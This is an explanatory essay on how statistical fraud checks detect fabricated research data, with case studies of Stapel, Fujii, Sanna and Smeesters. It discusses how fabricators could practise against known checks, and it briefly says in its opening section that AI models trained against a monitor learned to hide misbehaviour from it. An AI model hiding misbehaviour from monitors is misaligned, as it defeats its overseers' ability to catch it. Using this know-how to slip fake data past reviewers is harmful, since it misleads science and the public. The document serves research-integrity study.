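# How fabricators of research data adapt to known fraud checks, and the parallel with AI systems trained against monitors

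## What a fraud check tests and what a fabricator gains by knowing it

The US Office of Research Integrity (2024), which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Altering or leaving out real data is a separate offence, falsification. Colleagues, journal editors and investigators look for fabrication with fraud checks, which test whether the reported data could have come from the study described. Statisticians have published many of these checks, some with software to run them, so people who invent data can find out in advance how others will examine their numbers. AI researchers had a similar problem in 2025 and 2026, when models they had trained against a monitor learned to hide misbehaviour from it.

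A fraud check compares the data on the page with the data an honest study would have produced. The comparison is easiest where an outside record exists. In one case from the Office of Research Integrity's *Check Rightmost Digits for Uniform Distribution*, a researcher's notebook held radioactivity counts for spots that nobody had cut out of the experimental sheets, so no machine could have counted them. When no such record is available, as is often the case, *Fabrication in a study about honesty* (2024), a walk-through of a forensic analysis, relies on internal consistency and plausibility. Both depend on an idea of how honest data look, and a fabricator who has the same idea can try to make the data fit it.

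A check can produce a false positive, when an honest study fails it, or a false negative, when a fabricated study passes. A stricter threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A failed check can prompt a misconduct case but is not enough for a formal finding. For that, the Office of Research Integrity requires proof, on the balance of evidence, that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. It also requires due consideration of credible evidence of honest error.

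How a fabricator can respond to a check depends on what they know and what they can try out. A known check is one whose workings the fabricator knows before submitting the data. A held-out check is one the fabricator could not practise against, perhaps because nobody had published it yet, or because running it requires something they lack, such as another laboratory's genuine data. Whether a check is known or held-out depends on the fabricator, so a test from a 1995 paper is in effect held-out for someone who has never heard of it.

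### The last-digit test

Instruments often report more digits than a repeat experiment would reproduce. The Office of Research Integrity gives the example of a radioactivity count of 5179 that might come out as 5118 or 5134 the next time. The leading digits reflect the biology and the last ones are noise, so over many readings each final digit from 0 to 9 should turn up about equally often.

Take 200 measurements. Honest noise should give about 20 of each final digit, though hardly ever exactly 20, and the chi-square statistic adds up how far the ten counts stray:

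$$\chi^2 = \sum_{d=0}^{9} \frac{(O_d - 20)^2}{20}$$

Here $O_d$ is the number of measurements that end in the digit $d$. Because the ten counts must sum to 200, only nine of them can vary freely, so statisticians compare the total with a chi-square distribution with 9 degrees of freedom. For genuine data with evenly spread final digits, the total averages 9 and exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time, so 16.9 is the usual threshold. *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science* (Hartgerink, 2020) gives 50 values as the minimum for the test.

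Pitt and Hill (2013), in *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Numerical Data*, applied the test to notebooks from a radiation biology laboratory where one of them had worked. Staff there copied cell counts by hand from the display of an electronic counter. Of one researcher's 5,155 counts, 730 ended in 2 and only 335 in 4, and the chi-square was 456. The 2,942 counts of nine colleagues gave 16.0, just under the threshold. The sum below uses the suspect researcher's proportions, scaled down to 200 measurements.

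| Final digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest expectation | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Count | 18 | 24 | 28 | 16 | 13 | 28 | 14 | 17 | 14 | 28 |
| Contribution to chi-square | 0.20 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 2.45 | 3.20 | 1.80 | 0.45 | 1.80 | 3.20 |

The total is 17.9, just past the threshold. Pitt and Hill's inference that the researcher made the numbers up is based on these digits and on other oddities that the colleagues' data lacked.

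People find it hard to invent uniformly distributed digits, even when they try. Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman (1995), in *Data fabrication*, asked subjects to invent random three-digit lottery numbers and collected 8,280 digits. Many subjects could not keep the distribution uniform, and as a group they chose 1 most often and 5 least. The suspect in the radiation laboratory favoured 5, but the test can still detect this because chi-square rises with any unevenness. The lottery subjects were also concentrating on randomness, whereas a fabricator has to concentrate on the leading digits, which determine the result, and may not think about the last ones. Mosimann and colleagues concluded that even a fabricator who knew about the test might fail it.

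A fabricator can avoid this difficulty by generating the digits with a computer. RAND, the American research institute, ran this test on its published table of a million machine-made random digits, in 1,000 blocks of 1,000, and got the spread of chi-square values that theory predicts. Final digits from a sound generator therefore fail about 5% of the time, as often as genuine ones, so the test cannot tell them apart.

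However, uniform final digits are to be expected only in some kinds of data. Pitt and Hill want that expectation justified by a probability model, a simulation, or undisputed data of the same type before anyone applies the test. People who write down a large number tend to round it. Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, used this tendency in 2021 to examine a field experiment on honesty in which 13,488 customers of a car insurer had supposedly reported their odometer readings. The insurer's earlier readings included many multiples of 100 and 1,000. In the experiment's readings, such round numbers were no more common than any others and the final digits were uniform, as they would be if a random number generator had produced them. The data would therefore pass a test for uniform digits, even though they lacked the rounding expected when thousands of drivers write down their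 mileage.

### Practising against a known check

A fabricator who knows a check can avoid the obvious mistake and also run the check on their made-up data, discarding what fails and submitting what passes. This takes no special skill for the last-digit test, since anyone can run it with McCormick's *terminaldigits*, a free package for the statistics language R.

Suppose a check is strict enough that a fake passes only 5% of the time. (This is a separate figure from the 5% of honest data that fail the digit test.) With 50 independent private attempts, the chance that every one fails is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

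$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

An editor who receives the chosen fake sees a clean result and cannot know how many drafts came before it.

The 92% applies only to the known check. If the chosen fake then goes through an independent held-out check with the same pass rate, it has a 5% chance of passing, the same as a fake picked at random. Even fifty thousand attempts at the known check would not raise that chance, because passing one check does not change a fake's chance of passing the other.

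Independence is a strong assumption, though. Two checks are positively correlated when fakes that pass one also pass the other more often than fakes in general do. If each check passes 5% of fakes and the correlation between the two outcomes is $r$, the chosen fake passes the held-out check with probability $0.05 + 0.95r$. That is 24% when $r$ is 0.2 and about 53% when $r$ is 0.5. At $r = 1$ the fake is certain to pass, so the held-out check adds nothing to the known one. The correlation can also be negative, as the odometer readings suggest, because digits even enough to pass a test of uniformity are too even to have come from people who round.

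Establishing that two checks are independent is harder than it looks. Simonsohn (2019), in *Number-Bunching*, built a test of how often whole values repeat within a data set. He estimated how much repetition to expect by shuffling the decimal parts of the numbers among the observations. Shuffling preserves the frequency of every final digit, so uneven last digits alone cannot cause a failure. He tried the test on measurements of hand-sanitiser use in Chinese factories, which had already failed the last-digit test. In one of the two studies he examined, chance would produce as much repetition as he found less than once in a million times.

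The two tests use separate arithmetic, but the same data failed both. Someone who types in favourite numbers will probably have favourite digits too, and one change of method may remove both faults. The calculation above holds only if the checks are independent when applied to fabricated data, and studying honest data cannot establish that.

Hartgerink recognized that a fabricator could use published methods to test invented data until they went undetected, but he published anyway. He argued that open methods help a potentially large number of honest investigators, while only a few people would abuse them. He thought secrecy would make matters worse, because fewer people would be able to notice once a fabricator did evade the checks. He granted that publication might start a competition. The argument about secrecy seems right, but comparing the number of people on each side leaves out how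 much each side gains, and a single fabricator can gain a good deal when private attempts take almost no effort.

### How many flagged studies are fakes

Because fabrication is rare, even a check that nobody has learned to beat can flag more honest studies than fake ones. In Hartgerink's best case, the check catches every fake and wrongly flags 5% of honest studies, and fakes make up 2% of the literature. Among 10,000 studies, it would flag all 200 fakes and 490 of the 9,800 honest studies, so only 29% of the 690 flagged studies would be fake. The 2% comes from a survey estimate of how many scientists admit to having fabricated or falsified results at least once. That is different from the share of studies that are fake, which could be much higher or lower.

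If all 200 fabricators switch to numbers that fail the check exactly as often as honest data do, the check flags 10 of their studies, along with the same 490 honest ones. Fakes then make up 2% of the flagged studies, the same share an editor would expect from picking studies at random.

A second check can raise the share of fakes among flagged studies. If it also catches every fake and flags 5% of honest studies, about 25 of the 490 honest studies that failed the first check will fail the second, and fakes will make up 89% of the studies that fail both. But this again assumes that the checks are independent, this time for honest studies. A faulty instrument or an unusual way of rounding could make the same honest study fail both.

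### Why a fake may pass

Some fabricated data sets pass a check because the fabricator studied it, and others pass by accident. Adaptation, in the strict sense, means that a check has changed how people fake data. The final digits of the odometer readings are evenly distributed, as they would be if someone had faked them to pass the last-digit test. Yet *Fabrication in a study about honesty* supposes that whoever produced the readings expected no audit and took the easiest route through a spreadsheet. A random number generator saves typing, and it produces evenly distributed final digits whether or not the user intends them.

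The check may also have had little power, meaning little chance of flagging a fake. New samples of 200 measurements with the digit preferences in the table would cross the threshold about 85% of the time. With 25 measurements the figure drops to roughly 13%, so most such fakes would pass even though their maker had done nothing to evade the check. Crone (2025), in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, describes the research on detection tools as largely inconsistent, so low power is a real possibility whenever a fake gets through.

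We know mostly about fabricators who were caught, and a check that exposed a careless one owes its reputation to that case. Hartgerink estimates that only around a dozen cases a year become public in the United States and the Netherlands, among several hundred thousand researchers. He points out that any measure of a check's success based on known cases leaves out the undetected ones. If the undetected fabricators were more careful all along, a check could look strong for years and then appear to weaken when somebody happens to find a fake that had passed it, even though people fabricate data the same way as before.

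These explanations call for different evidence. Showing adaptation requires a sign that fabricators changed their methods after the check appeared, such as a fabricator's own account, or fakes that improve on a published test but not on unpublished ones. Fakes that pass a check even though their makers had never heard of it show that the check has low power. The bias towards caught fabricators is the hardest to remove using real cases. Partly for that reason, researchers between 2016 and 2019 invited colleagues to fabricate data on request, so that they could study every fake, whether or not a check caught it.

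## Before 2012: fake data made to convince colleagues and reviewers

Before 2012, colleagues, thesis examiners and journal reviewers seldom saw a study's data. They read a manuscript with averages and test results and judged whether these looked plausible. Many psychology journals made authors sign a form promising that they had followed proper procedures and would share their data, but never checked whether this was true. To convince these readers, a fabricator had to know what they thought a good result looked like.

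Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, worked at the universities of Amsterdam, Groningen and Tilburg. At Tilburg he became dean and taught his department's course on research ethics. After his exposure in 2011, each university appointed a committee, and the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees reported jointly on all his publications in *Falende wetenschap* (2012). Levelt, who chaired the coordinating committee, later wrote in a letter to *The Psychologist* that 55 of the 137 publications were fraudulent and another 10 showed serious evidence of fraud. Ten dissertations that Stapel had supervised were also at least partly fraudulent.

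### Results made to order

Stapel usually began with real scientific work. He and a doctoral student or colleague developed a theory, designed an experiment to test it and prepared the questionnaires. He often asked the partner for a table of the results they expected, so he knew beforehand what the partner hoped to see. Then he said he would run the experiment himself, at schools where he had contacts. In fact he threw the questionnaires into a skip and typed a made-up data file at his computer, working from a blank copy. A few weeks later the partner received data in which most of the predictions had come true.

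At other times Stapel altered real data. Student assistants in Groningen entered the answers and sent him the file, which he changed before passing it on to the doctoral student. The committees obtained both versions of some files and could see the changes. He also offered colleagues data sets that he claimed were old ones he had lying around, and these fit their current projects perfectly. On at least one occasion, after a journal had sent comments on a manuscript, he took the data back for further analysis. The file he returned had about ten extra observations, and all the hypotheses now held. This is the closest the case comes to documented adaptation, since he changed the data after a reader had responded to them.

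Stapel's own account of his motives supports this. In a passage of his memoir quoted in Error Statistics' *A new generation of poster children of fraud in behavioral science* (2023), he sits alone in his office and changes "an unexpected 2 into a 4", then a 3 into a 5. The results had disappointed him, and he felt that his thorough reading of the literature entitled him to adjust them. However, in the foreword to the English translation, *Faking Science* (2014), Stapel calls the book a personal, selective and biased story. He told the Levelt committee that he had no system and worked quickly because he did not really want to know what he was doing. The committees' reconstruction rests on interviews, emails and data files, so it is much better evidence of what he did than the memoir is, but there is little evidence of his motives besides his own word.

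Readers' expectations also put honest data at a disadvantage. Some of Stapel's doctoral students in Tilburg ran real experiments alongside the ones he faked. None of the real experiments led to publications, because their findings were much less interesting than those in the data he supplied. Co-authors told the committees that editors and reviewers sometimes asked them to drop variables or conditions that did not fit the paper's story. A check based on such expectations can favor fake results over genuine ones.

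### Keeping others away from the data

A plausible result was safe only as long as nobody examined the data behind it, so Stapel arranged for data supposedly collected in schools to come to him and never to his partners. He would say in Groningen that data came from the laboratory in Tilburg, and in Tilburg that they came from Groningen.

Scientific American's *Failing the scientists-in-training* describes how Stapel fabricated results for his colleague Ad Vingerhoets, who wanted to know whether children would share more candy after seeing a picture of a tearful face. Stapel came back with a clear effect, scribbled on a sheet of paper with means, standard deviations and a figure for reliability. Vingerhoets started writing the paper, then wondered whether boys and girls had differed and asked for the data. Stapel replied that nobody had entered them into a computer yet. He had prepared the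 numbers a reader would expect in the article, but no data for answering other questions.

He discouraged further questions with both friendship and threats. Doctoral students had dinner at his house, and he let them know that doubts about the data showed a lack of trust. When a master's student found suspicious patterns, he told her that anyone who wanted a job there had to show they could finish something and just write up the results. His reputation helped too. Callaway reports in *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work by Social Psychologist* that colleagues who called his work too good to be true had meant it as a compliment. In Groningen, some of his students had poor data that led nowhere, which made the others' beautiful data easier to believe.

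The people who became suspicious were mostly junior. Scientific American's *Reluctance to act on suspicions about fellow scientists* describes a graduate student who noticed anomalies in three experiments in the spring of 2010 and asked for the raw data. Stapel said he no longer had them. Young researchers in Tilburg raised concerns with senior staff three times in 2010 and 2011. The first two reports led to nothing, as did the suspicions of two professors. The university's designated confidential adviser was its rector, an intimidating person for a student to approach without firm proof. At the end of August 2011, three young researchers who had collected details for months took them to the head of the department. He went straight to the rector, and Stapel soon confessed.

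### What statisticians found afterwards

Once the committees' statisticians had the files, they found many oddities. The most visible was the size of the effects. For comparison, students in Tilburg tabulated results from recent issues of two leading social psychology journals. On average, the effects in those journals explained 22% of the variation in outcomes, and four in five explained less than 35%. Some of Stapel's publications reported effects that explained 85% or even 95%. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, 85% puts the averages about 4.8 standard deviations apart, so the groups' scores would barely overlap. The average gap in the two journals was 0.69 standard deviations.

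Measurement error makes such figures even harder to believe. If 40% of the variation in a questionnaire's scores is error, an experimental treatment can explain at most the other 60%. An effect that explains 55% of the total variation would then explain 92% of the variation that isn't error. After correcting for error in this way, the statisticians regularly found values of 90% or more in Stapel's work.

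They also found signs of copying. In one article, experiments that supposedly repeated the same condition on different people had averages that agreed to four decimal places. In some data files, rows from one experiment reappeared in another. The statisticians noticed this when they sorted the participants by score instead of by number. Hardly anyone had skipped a question, although people filling in paper questionnaires nearly always leave some gaps.

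The committees thought reviewers should have noticed something was wrong, and blamed a general neglect of scientific standards. An opinion piece in Univers, *The Levelt critique of social psychology is “sloppy science”*, replied that the committees already knew most of the research was fraudulent, while the reviewers had been judging a star with an unblemished reputation. That is a fair defence of a reviewer who accepted an unusually large effect, but a weaker defence of one who passed identical averages, or the article that reported $t = 0.90$ as significant at the 5% level, when $t$ normally has to be about 2. A reader could have caught these errors without suspecting fraud, but reviewers missed them because they were judging the story rather than checking the numbers.

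### Final digits in a disputed notebook

Stapel confessed, so the case against him did not have to rest on statistics alone. In an earlier American dispute, the accused scientist denied everything, and government statisticians analyzed the digits in her notebooks to try to find out whether she had invented the data.

In 1986, Thereza Imanishi-Kari, an immunologist then at MIT, published a paper in the journal *Cell* with the Nobel laureate David Baltimore. They reported that giving mice a foreign antibody gene changed the antibodies made by the animals' own genes. Margot O'Toole, a postdoctoral researcher in the laboratory, found notebook pages that did not seem to support the paper. The dispute led to federal investigations and congressional hearings, and the Secret Service examined the notebooks' paper and ink. James Mosimann and other statisticians studied the radioactivity counts that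 Imanishi-Kari had written by hand and found that the final digits in the disputed pages were not evenly spread. This began the use of terminal-digit analysis, the last-digit test, in misconduct cases.

In 1994 the Office of Research Integrity found Imanishi-Kari guilty on 19 charges and proposed to bar her from federal research money for ten years. She appealed, and in June 1996 an appeals panel of the US Department of Health and Human Services ruled that the office had not proved any of the charges.

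Because of that ruling, the case does not count as a fake that the test caught. Uneven digits show that something other than counting noise shaped the numbers, but invention is only one possible cause. Somebody copying counts by hand may round some of them or misread them in a consistent way. The case also provides no evidence about adaptation, because nobody keeping a notebook in the mid-1980s had reason to expect such a test.

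Investigators needed numbers they knew were invented to learn how invented digits look. Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman collected such numbers in the lottery experiment in *Data fabrication*, published while the appeal was pending. Their subjects' digits were uneven, which made the test more credible as a way to detect invented data but could not rule out innocent causes for uneven digits in a particular notebook.

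### Inventing data on request

The lottery subjects invented digits unconnected to any study. Akhtar-Danesh and Dehghan-Kooshkghazi (2003) studied something closer to actual research fraud in *How does correlation structure differ between real and fabricated data-sets?* They asked faculty members at three universities to make up data sets, then compared these with three real ones and with computer simulations. In two of the tasks, participants invented values for a pair of variables that were strongly correlated in one real data set and unrelated in the other.

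The invented variables were generally more strongly correlated than the real ones, even when participants knew that the true correlation was zero. More than 40% of participants produced correlations above 0.70. In a scatter plot, such data lie much closer to a line than most real measurements do. The academics seem to have found it hard to invent two columns of numbers independently.

In a third task, however, participants invented scores for two groups, knowing how far apart the real groups were, and many made the difference too small or left it out. So invented effects are not always too large. Unlike Stapel, who needed striking results for publication, these participants had no theory to defend and nothing to gain. A check only for enormous effects would have passed many of their data sets. The participants also had no fraud check to beat, so the experiment measured their habits, not their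 ability to adapt.

### Benford's law

Andreas Diekmann, a sociologist, tested another idea, which auditors were already using to look for invented accounts. In many collections of numbers, small first digits are much more common than large ones. According to Benford's law, the share of numbers whose first digit is $d$ is

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

The reason is easiest to see in a savings account that grows at a steady rate. The balance must double to get from 100 to 200, and its first digit is 1 the whole time. It needs to grow by only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends much less time with 9 as its first digit. Numbers spread smoothly over several powers of ten follow much the same pattern. The law also gives frequencies for the second digit, which are far more even.

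| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share as first digit (%) | – | 30.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Share as second digit (%) | 12.0 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.5 |

The law does not hold for all data. Nearly all adult heights in centimetres begin with 1, and the digits in answers on a seven-point scale depend on the respondents' opinions. An investigator therefore has to show that honest data of the same type obey the law before treating a departure from it as evidence against anyone.

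Diekmann (2007), in *Not the First Digit!*, compared published regression coefficients, which estimate how much one quantity changes when another rises by one unit, with coefficients invented by students. The first and second digits of the published coefficients roughly followed Benford's law. The first digits of the invented coefficients also became rarer from 1 to 9, even though most people have never heard of the law. Their later digits fitted the law less well.

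A likely explanation is that fabricators think about a number's size, which its first digit largely determines. Someone inventing believable coefficients will write many small values and a few large ones, which gives the first digits roughly the right pattern. The students would then have passed the check without using any knowledge of it.

Diekmann concluded that investigators should look at later digits. But second digits are also a poor target, because Benford's law predicts that they are distributed almost evenly. If a fabricator's second digits were perfectly even, a chi-square test at the usual 5% threshold would need about 1,300 numbers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few articles contain that many. Fabricators with strong favourite digits would be easier to catch, but digit tests did no better than chance in the later experiments of 2016 to 2019, in which researchers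 fabricated data meant to escape detection.

### Variation and relations between variables

Stapel took great care over the results his readers would look at: the direction of an effect, its agreement with the theory and a convincing description of the experiment. He took much less care over chance variation. In one article, 24 comparisons between an experimental and a control group were meant to show no difference, and all 24 had an $F$ value below 1. $F$ compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and averages about 1 when there is no real difference. With two groups it then falls below 1 about 68% of the time. For 24 independent comparisons in a row, the chance is

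$$0.68^{24} \approx 0.0001$$

or about one in 10,000. A reader who wants to see no difference is pleased by each of these results separately, and has to consider them together to notice that they are too good. Using the article's own figures, the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees concluded that only manipulation could explain the series.

Relations among three or more variables gave Stapel even more trouble. Suppose that, in theory, a frightening situation makes people anxious, and anxiety makes them judge others harshly. If the situation works only through anxiety, its correlation with harshness should equal the product of the other two correlations. When each of those is 0.5, the product is 0.25. A fabricator who fills in one pair of columns at a time may give the situation and harshness a correlation of 0.8, because that is the main result. Each pair looks fine by itself. But among people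 who are equally anxious, the situation and harshness would still have a correlation of 0.73, when under the theory it should be zero. The committees found odd relations of this kind in Stapel's data and treated them as a reason to look further, since a mistaken theory could produce the same pattern in honest data.

There is no sign that Stapel tried to beat such tests. He had little interest in statistics and no reason to expect anyone to run the tests on his files. His neglect of variation is therefore evidence of how someone fabricates data for human readers, but a poor guide to what a fabricator who expected a statistician would do. Statistical tests of published trials helped expose the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii in 2012, but he too had fabricated his data before anyone was likely to run those tests.

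It is also unclear how typical Stapel was. He involved dozens of collaborators, which gave many people a chance to notice something, and he typed in his fabricated data by hand. The committees remarked that this simple method, unlike more advanced statistical ones, almost certainly produces unrealistic results. A contemporary who worked alone and used the more advanced methods would have been much harder to catch. Even in Stapel's case, none of the data survived for the 32 publications from his early career in Amsterdam, and he said he could recall no fraud there. The committee for that period had only the printed results to examine, and found strong indications of fraud in seven articles but no proof.

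## 2012 to 2016: statistical tests are published and fakes are compared with them

Simonsohn (2012) argues in *Just post it* that fabricating undetectable data requires an understanding of both the subject and chance. A fabricator has to know what such measurements usually look like, what they correlate with and what outliers occur, and also how much the results of honest studies vary from sample to sample. Stapel knew his subject well enough to convince his colleagues but took little care over chance, as did several others whom statisticians exposed in 2012. The tests that caught them became public soon afterwards. Anyone can learn about chance from a textbook or simulate it with a random number generator. Knowledge of the subject is harder to acquire, and by 2014 a graduate student in California had apparently taken it from someone else's survey.

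### A warning about headaches

Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, published many trials of drugs for nausea and vomiting after surgery, especially granisetron. In April 2000, *Anesthesia & Analgesia* printed a letter about these trials by Kranke, Apfel and colleagues, *Reported data on granisetron and postoperative nausea and vomiting*. They found that nearly the same number of patients in group after group had headaches, a common side effect of such drugs. In a lecture, *Can we trust the data?* (2024), the English anaesthetist John Carlisle recalls a typical result in which 3 of 40 patients had a headache in the placebo group and in each of two groups given a drug.

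One such result means little. If 7.5% of patients get a headache whatever they receive, the number in a group of 40 follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that three groups have the same number is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{40}\left[\binom{40}{k}\,0.075^{k}\,0.925^{40-k}\right]^{3} \approx 0.034$$

That is about one trial in 30, but five independent trials would all do this only about once in 23 million times. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Using Science to Sniff out Science That's Too Good to Be True*, reports that more than a dozen of Fujii's papers had exactly the same number of headaches, and that the letter put the odds against this at more than 100 million to one.

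The editors invited Fujii to reply in print, so he knew from 2000 that others had noticed the pattern. Tramèr, the editor of a European anaesthesia journal, writes in *The Fujii story* (2013) that the reply satisfied nobody and the affair was closed. In 2002 a panel of experts, including Tramèr, met to write guidelines on nausea after surgery. By then Fujii had published almost 70 trials on the subject, which made up nearly all the literature on granisetron. The panel left him out without giving a reason, and nobody asked for one. When Carlisle reviewed the same drugs in 2006, lawyers at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, made him keep Fujii's trials in the main analysis because no institution had investigated them.

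Fujii's publishing habits did change after the letter. Until 2000 almost all his papers appeared in anaesthesia journals. After 2005 barely a third did, and the rest went to journals in gynaecology, surgery and other fields, whose editors had probably not heard about the headache data. He also published much less. He may have been avoiding readers who knew about him, but Tramèr adds that most of the anaesthesia journals seem to have stopped accepting his work, which would have had the same effect. Neither explanation requires a change in how he made up his numbers, and there is no evidence of one, so his move to other journals does not count as adaptation.

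### Baseline data that are too alike

In 2010 Carlisle asked the editor of the journal *Anaesthesia* to have Fujii's work investigated, and the editor suggested that he do it himself. Carlisle decided to use the baseline data, which are the ages, weights and other measurements that a trial reports from before treatment. If patients are assigned to groups at random, any difference between the groups at that stage is due to chance. The baseline data are the only part of a trial where a statistician knows in advance how the p-values should be distributed.

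A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Take a trial with two groups of 50 patients whose weights have a standard deviation of 10 kg. The standard error of the difference between the two average weights, which is the typical size of a chance difference, is then

$$10\sqrt{\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{50}} = 2 \text{ kg}$$

Random allocation will put the averages more than 3.92 kg apart in 5% of such trials, and in exactly those trials the p-value is below 0.05. It will put them less than 0.25 kg apart in 10% of trials, and there the p-value is above 0.9. The same holds at every point on the scale. For any value $x$ between 0 and 1,

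$$P(p \le x) = x$$

so the p-values from many honest trials should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with as many in the top tenth as in the bottom tenth.

Someone inventing a table of baseline data wants the groups to look comparable, because readers expect randomisation to make them so. They may write 61.3 kg for one group and 61.4 kg for the other, then make age, height and length of operation just as similar. Every p-value is then close to 1, yet ten independent p-values would all be above 0.9 by chance only once in ten billion times. Groups that differ too much give p-values close to 0 instead, and Carlisle's method looks for too many p-values near either 0 or 1 (Retraction Watch, 2017).

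In 2012, Carlisle published an analysis of 168 of Fujii's trials. He estimated that honest allocation would produce p-values as unevenly spread as theirs less than once in a decillion (10³³) analyses. His original method was inaccurate for averages that the papers had rounded heavily. In a comparison of 158 of the trials, simulations that allow for the rounding reduce the number with a probability below 0.001 from 56 to 30. Chance should have produced fewer than one.

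The test needs this many trials because a single honest trial can fail it for innocent reasons. If a paper rounds weights to the nearest kilogram, two groups will often have identical averages and a p-value of 1. Some trials deliberately balance the groups for age or sex, which makes them more alike than random assignment would. Authors also sometimes print a standard error instead of a standard deviation. With 50 patients per group, the printed figure is then about a seventh of what it should be, and an ordinary difference between the groups looks enormous. Weight and height are also correlated, so their p-values from one trial are not independent evidence. These problems could not plausibly explain the results of dozens of trials by one man.

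Fujii's outcomes were too regular as well. Carlisle (2012), in *A meta-analysis of prevention of postoperative nausea and vomiting*, compared them with other authors' results using a standard measure of how much trials disagree:

$$I^2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of trials and $Q$ is a chi-square statistic that averages about $k-1$ when the trials differ only by chance. Sixteen trials of granisetron against nausea by other authors had a $Q$ of 43.6, which makes $I^2$ about 66%. Fujii's 28 trials had a $Q$ of 19.0, below the expected 27, so $I^2$ was zero. A single zero is not unusual when trials measure the same effect. But Fujii had zeros for most combinations of drug and outcome, while for the same five drugs the other authors' $I^2$ was above 20% in every case but one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fujii, because one team working in one way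 should get more consistent results than dozens of hospitals. Granisetron was also much more effective in his trials, where it cut the risk of nausea by 60%, against 36% in the other trials.

A fabricator who knew about the baseline test could pass it by having a computer draw both groups at random from the same population. The p-values would then be evenly spread for the same reason as those from genuine trials. The data would still have other weaknesses, such as unnatural relations between measurements on the same patient, or results that no other hospital can repeat. Investigators could also still ask where the patients came from. Fujii claimed more than 7,200 patients by 2002 in his trials of nausea alone, almost 1,000 a year.

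Institutions settled the case by looking for original data and ethical approval. In 2011 Fujii submitted an article to the *Canadian Journal of Anesthesia*, whose editors found some of the data implausible and wrote to the head of his department at Toho University. The university found that the study had no ethical approval and could not establish that it had taken place. In April 2012, after Carlisle's analysis appeared, 23 editors asked all of Fujii's institutions to check his work. The institutions accepted 9 of 192 papers as authentic. For the other 183 they could find no original data or no evidence of ethical approval, and journals began retracting them.

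There is no evidence that Fujii knew of the test. His retracted papers date from 1991 to 2011, and Carlisle worked out the method only after 2010. Fujii knew about the headache calculation, which rests on the same idea that groups in real trials differ by chance. He might have drawn the general lesson from it, but most of his trials were already in print by then.

### Standard deviations that agree too well

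Meanwhile, Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, was examining papers by two social psychologists, Lawrence Sanna and Dirk Smeesters. He started with only the printed averages and standard deviations.

Sanna had predicted that people behave more kindly when they are physically higher up. In one experiment, 15 participants walked onto a theatre stage, 15 went down into the orchestra pit and 15 stayed on the level. Each then poured hot sauce for another person to eat. The stage group poured 39.74 grams on average, the pit group 85.74 and the level group 65.73. The standard deviations, which measure how much people within a group differed from one another, were 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65. The pit group's average was more than twice the stage group's, but their standard deviations differed by only 2%.

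Standard deviations vary by chance just as averages do. For a group of $n$ people, the standard error of a standard deviation $s$ is roughly $s/\sqrt{2n}$. Simonsohn took the average spread of 25.11 and compared the actual scatter of the three standard deviations, which is 0.535, with the scatter to expect from 15 people per group:

$$\Psi = \frac{0.535}{25.11/\sqrt{2 \times 15}} = \frac{0.535}{4.58} \approx 0.117$$

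In honest data this ratio should be around 1. For three groups, the chance of a value as low as $\Psi$ is about $1-e^{-\Psi^2}$, which here gives 1.4%. Simonsohn instead simulated the experiment 100,000 times and got standard deviations this similar in 1.3% of the runs. His simulation assumed that the three true standard deviations were equal, which favoured Sanna, because any real difference would have made such similar figures even less likely.

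A result of 1.3% is much too weak to accuse anyone, given how many papers contain three standard deviations. Simonsohn therefore combined it with two more experiments from the same article, and only 15 of 100,000 simulated articles had standard deviations as similar as the real one's. In an older article by Sanna, which Simonsohn had not yet examined when he thought of the test, the odds of such similarity were below one in 58 billion. Similar experiments by other researchers had much more varied standard deviations. In the raw data Sanna sent him, the range of values was also nearly the same in every group. In the hot sauce experiment, the ranges were 76, 76 and 74 grams, although a single unusual participant can change a range.

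### Smeesters's quiz scores

The average scores in the article by Smeesters were too similar. He and a colleague had asked 169 people to write about Albert Einstein, Kate Moss, a professor or a model, then given them a 20-question quiz in a red, blue or white folder. This made 12 groups of about 14. The theory predicted high scores in six groups and low scores in the other six. The six high averages were 11.43, 11.71, 11.77, 11.85, 12.00 and 12.07. Even if all six groups had been equally good at the quiz, the standard deviation of their averages should have been nearly 0.8, but it was 0.23. The low averages were just as close together. Simonsohn got averages this similar in 21 of 100,000 simulations. The averages in two other articles by Smeesters were also too similar.

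In the raw data, he found that no score occurred more than three times in any of the 12 groups. People who make up random numbers tend to spread them out and avoid repeats, and scores this even appeared in only 21 of 100,000 simulations of honest data. The two oddities were only weakly correlated in the simulations (0.16), and no simulated data set showed both. This makes an innocent coincidence very unlikely, though simulations of honest data cannot show whether the two oddities are also nearly unrelated in fabricated data.

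In a different experiment, Smeesters had asked people how much they would pay for each of two very similar black T-shirts. People tend to favor multiples of five when they name a price, but in his data these were no more common than if people had picked numbers at random. The odometer readings in the insurance experiment lacked round numbers in the same way. Someone willing to pay a lot for one shirt should also have offered a lot for the other. Simonsohn ran the study again with the same pictures and found a correlation of 0.80 between the two prices, compared with −0.67 in Smeesters's data.

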